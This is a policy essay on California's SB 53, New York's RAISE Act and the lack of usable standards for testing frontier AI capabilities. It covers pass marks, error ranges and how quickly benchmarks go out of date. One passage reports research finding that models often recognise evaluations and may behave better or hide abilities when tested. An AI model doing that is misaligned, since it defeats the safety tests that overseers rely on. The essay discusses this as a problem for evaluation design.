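California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own rules, whereas the EU gave them a code to follow. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to explain how they use outside standards. It doesn't name any, so how much this requirement achieves depends on whether useful standards exist for developers to cite.

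### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who uses, or starts to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

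The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include setting capability thresholds, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased weights, and managing the risks of the developer's own use of its models.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they "approach" incorporating standards into their safety frameworks, which is a light duty. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had reviewed the published standards and found none that suited its models, as long as that was true. A specific promise is riskier, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company that promises to follow a NIST guide and skips a step may have to pay a penalty, while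 a rival that promised nothing doesn't face that risk. The law can therefore make a voluntary standard binding through a company's own promise, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. They normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

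SB 53 counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law missed the OpenAI break-in of July 2026, and this narrow definition probably explains why. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the idea behind SB 53 is that companies know the most about their models, so the state should trust them to design their own safeguards, make them disclose the evidence, and check their claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final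 text only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law is hard to keep up to date. Starting in January 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, based partly on accepted standards, but only the legislature can make those changes. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The proposal for federal standard-setting would work only if somebody could write a good standard. On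 present evidence, AEI's caution seems reasonable for tests, though less so for record-keeping.

### New York, and Washington's duty under the TBT Agreement

The New York legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops that ban and copies most of SB 53, including the thresholds and the clause on standards. But developers must describe their practices "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours, and face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. They must also register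 with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and cover its costs. The department can write further rules, so New York could add detail without passing another law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, and there are bills in Michigan and Massachusetts too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws all let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. In California and New York this option covers only incident reports, so a developer that passed a future federal capability test would still have to publish its framework in both states.

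Under Article 3 of the TBT Agreement, the federal government must take whatever reasonable measures it can to make the states follow the agreement's rules on technical regulations, and may not encourage them to break those rules. It must also notify other WTO members of state regulations on much the same conditions as its own, unless it has already notified a federal rule with similar content. This duty to notify covers only governments directly below the national level, so it applies to California's regulations but not San Francisco's.

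SB 53 probably gives other countries little basis for a trade complaint, because it mostly regulates what a company writes and discloses. The closest it comes to a product rule is the report on each model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, which resembles a label. That would change if New York's financial regulator made a particular safety test compulsory. A foreign government could then raise the rule at the World Trade Organization, and US federal officials would have to defend a test that a state regulator wrote.

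### What a developer can cite

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and warn that firms no longer know which ones to follow. Very few of these standards deal with dangerous capabilities. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield wrote in September 2024 that safety institutes, NIST, CEN and CENELEC were working out the technical details of frontier tests. CEN and CENELEC have since concentrated on high-risk systems, and the others have published mostly guidance.

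NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the agency's frontier work. CAISI has apparently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

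These are the main documents a developer could cite on testing:

| Author | Document | Date and status | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems | 2025, technical specification | Process |
| ETSI | TS 104 223, baseline cybersecurity for AI | April 2025, later a European standard | Security requirements and process |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023, voluntary guidance | Process |
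| NIST | AI 600-1, a supplement on generative AI | July 2024, voluntary guidance | Process |
| CAISI's predecessor | AI 800-1, on managing misuse risk | January 2025, second draft | Process |
| CAISI | AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | January 2026, draft | How to run and report a test |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on capability assessments and thresholds | April and June 2025, industry guidance | Process |
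| Network of safety institutes | Joint testing exercises | November 2024 to July 2025, published findings | Trial tests |

None of the eight documents sets a limit on a model's dangerous capabilities. AI 800-2 comes closest to a usable test standard because it covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result. Two laboratories that followed it should get more comparable scores, but they would still have to decide what score was too high. Under AI 800-1, developers define unacceptable risk for themselves, much as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

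The Frontier Model Forum's reports are the most specific to frontier models and fit SB 53's phrase "industry-consensus best practices" well. But the Forum's members are among the companies that the law regulates, and it does not stop them from satisfying the clause on standards by citing guidance they wrote together.

Developers can also cite promises to the White House. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company that wrote the commitment into its California framework would make it legally binding in that state. Two months earlier, the White House was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, but officials had not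 yet settled what counted as a frontier model or how the review would work (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

### What outside standards add to one framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a good example of a developer drawing on outside work. The company published the third version in September 2025, the month SB 53 became law. The framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give people with modest resources significant help towards a mass-casualty weapon. For most of these capabilities, it uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, to recommend how well the company should protect the model's weights.

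RAND's scale has five levels. Google DeepMind recommends roughly level 2 for a model with the weapons capability, level 3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. According to Belfield, a company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and no AI company had reached that level in 2024.

The RAND scale makes the framework more precise than a vague promise of "strong security", because level 3 describes the attackers that the defences should stop, and an outside expert could check whether they would. But the scale covers only theft. Google DeepMind itself chose which dangerous capabilities to test for, how to test for them and at what point a result becomes worrying. Because the scale comes from a research report and no standards body has approved it, it would count at most as a best practice under SB 53.

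An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like the one Anthropic announced in January 2025, adds assurance about a company's procedures. A developer with both the certificate and an assessment on RAND's scale would have outside support for its management and security, but not for its decision that a model is safe to release.

### Is the science ready for a pass mark?

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 show how hard it is to turn a result into a pass or a fail. In one test, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, both plus or minus 13 percentage points. Access to the model raised the average score by a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic had decided in advance that a factor of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that 5 or more meant significant extra risk.

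The model passed on the averages, but at the extremes of the error ranges the factor could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). The same data are therefore consistent with both a clear pass and a clear failure. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. A company can choose to be this cautious, but a regulator that blocks a product has to defend its pass mark. The pass mark of 2.8 was one company's judgement, since nobody has measured how scores on such a test relate to real attacks.

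A larger trial would narrow the error range, but it would not settle which test to use. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A RAND exercise published the year before found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a chatbot. The RAND exercise used older models, so the results don't contradict each other. But the two tests measure different things, and a model could fail a standard based on the virology questions yet pass one based on the planning exercise.

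Different testers can get different results from the same test. In the safety institutes' joint exercises, details such as the number of attempts and the model's settings affected the scores. A developer that could choose these details could use them to raise its model's score.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked several models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for humans. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide an ability. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A published standard makes the problem worse, because its wording can end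 up in the next model's training data.

Qiao and colleagues still recommend setting capability thresholds before release where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The aim is sensible, but many governments could not act on such thresholds. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the same assessment had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

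### What committees could write now

A process standard does not need to settle how much risk is too much. SB 53 already makes large developers summarise their risk assessments but sets no format, so a committee could usefully require them to report:

- the exact version of the model they tested, and which safeguards were on
- the tools, time and number of attempts the model had
- the comparison group and the range of error
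- any sign that the model recognised the test
- whether the questions could have been in its training data
- the result that would have stopped the release, and the date on which the company chose it

Most of this would stay useful as models change, and it would let California compare developers. The last item matters most, because a company that picks its threshold after seeing the score can always pass. However, a developer could report an alarming result correctly and still release the model.

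A pass-or-fail standard would prevent that, but it needs a test that predicts harm and an agreed limit. Some dangers are closer to having both than others. Testers can build a copy of a company network and see whether a model breaks in, which gives a fairly clear answer about that network. They cannot ethically run the equivalent experiment for a biological attack, so they rely on substitutes such as quizzes and harmless laboratory tasks.

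Without such a limit, a standard could require that a new model give no more dangerous help than the models anyone can already download. Regulators would only need to know which of two scores is higher, not how a score relates to deaths. But the standard could gradually weaken, because a single reckless release would allow every other company to release a model just as dangerous.

Demand for a stricter kind of standard is growing. In early December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI progress, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If such limits applied to a model's capabilities, the state would need an agreed way to measure those capabilities.

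### How fast a test goes out of date

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, gives a rough idea of how quickly a test can lose its value. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, an average rise of roughly 3.1 points a month.

The European Commission asked for its first AI standards 20 months before the exam existed. In month 41 after that request, it cited EN 18286, a standard on quality management, and Anthropic published the 74.2% score 26 days later. Almost all of the rise in scores therefore happened while Europe was finishing that one standard.

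Here is how far the score would rise, at the same average rate, during some of the procedures that governments have used or would have to follow:

| Procedure | Months | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| WTO comment and waiting periods | 8 | 25 |
| EU code of practice, from first meeting to publication | 9½ | 29 |
| EN 18286, from request to publication | 38 | 117 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, from advisory group to publication | 50 | 154 |

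The last two figures are impossible on a 100-point exam. At this rate, a test that was very hard when the committee started would have become too easy well before the committee finished. If a committee had set a warning line at 30% in January 2025, models would have crossed it about seven months later.

The calculation is crude because progress was not steady and some of the rise came from Claude Fable 5.2's ability to use tools. The exam also measures academic knowledge, so a high score does not mean a model is dangerous. The slow procedures in the table produced management standards, which go out of date much more slowly than exams, so the comparison is not a fair criticism of EN 18286. It is still a good reason not to use those procedures to write a capability test.

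Even plans for improving the system are slow. Faveri and colleagues' public-sector roadmap runs for 60 months in four overlapping phases, and the first phase, which includes early standardisation, takes 18 months.

### Ways to write standards faster

#### Annexes that change often

A committee could put the lasting requirements in the main text and the tests in an annex that a smaller group revises every few months. The main text would require developers to remove a model's safeguards, test whether it helps with biological weapons, and report the range of error. WTO procedure probably allows these revisions, as long as they don't change the method or the pass mark.

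Few people can follow a document that changes every quarter. A developer can assign staff to it, but a consumer group or a small national body can't. Limiting what the annex may contain would help. The small group could replace a test that models had learned to beat, while any change to the acceptable level of risk would go back to the full membership or to a public authority.

#### Provisional specifications

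ISO and IEC already have types of document that are quicker to produce. A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority of the committee's participating members who vote. It lasts three years, and the committee can renew it once before it must either become a more permanent document or lapse. SC 42's overview of testing is a technical specification, which needs a two-thirds majority.

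An expiry date suits frontier testing because it makes someone decide whether an old test is still worth keeping. But three years is a long time judging by *Humanity's Last Exam*, so a specification for capability tests should probably expire within a year. Such a specification's status in trade law is also uncertain. WTO rulings have not settled whether an international standard needs consensus, and a simple majority is much weaker support than ISO's usual 75%.

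#### Drafting by public institutes

Government institutes have tested frontier models for several years and do not sell them, so they are well placed to write the first draft of a standard. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out a plan to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute acknowledges that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, but it is not seeking to make anything mandatory.

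ETSI's cybersecurity specification shows that a government code can become a standard quickly. The British government published a voluntary code on the security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI issued TS 104 223, which builds on it, that April. Drafting of the two documents overlapped, so the work took longer than three months, but the committee had an existing text to work from. Security is also easier to standardize than dangerous capabilities, because engineers already agreed on most of the measures.

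Moving this fast can leave other countries with little to do except approve. NIST avoided that problem when it chose a new encryption standard between 1997 and 2001. It invited designs from anywhere, let cryptographers around the world attack them in public, and picked one by two Belgians. ISO and IEC included the design in an international standard in 2005. By contrast, China drafted WAPI behind closed doors, which contributed to its rejection at ISO.

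An institute could run a similar contest for methods of testing models. It could not publish the most dangerous questions, but it could publish everything else, including how it scores the answers and how well the method identified older models whose abilities are known. Foreign institutes with security clearance could then check the secret questions. Most countries would still have to trust others' checks of those questions, which matter most.
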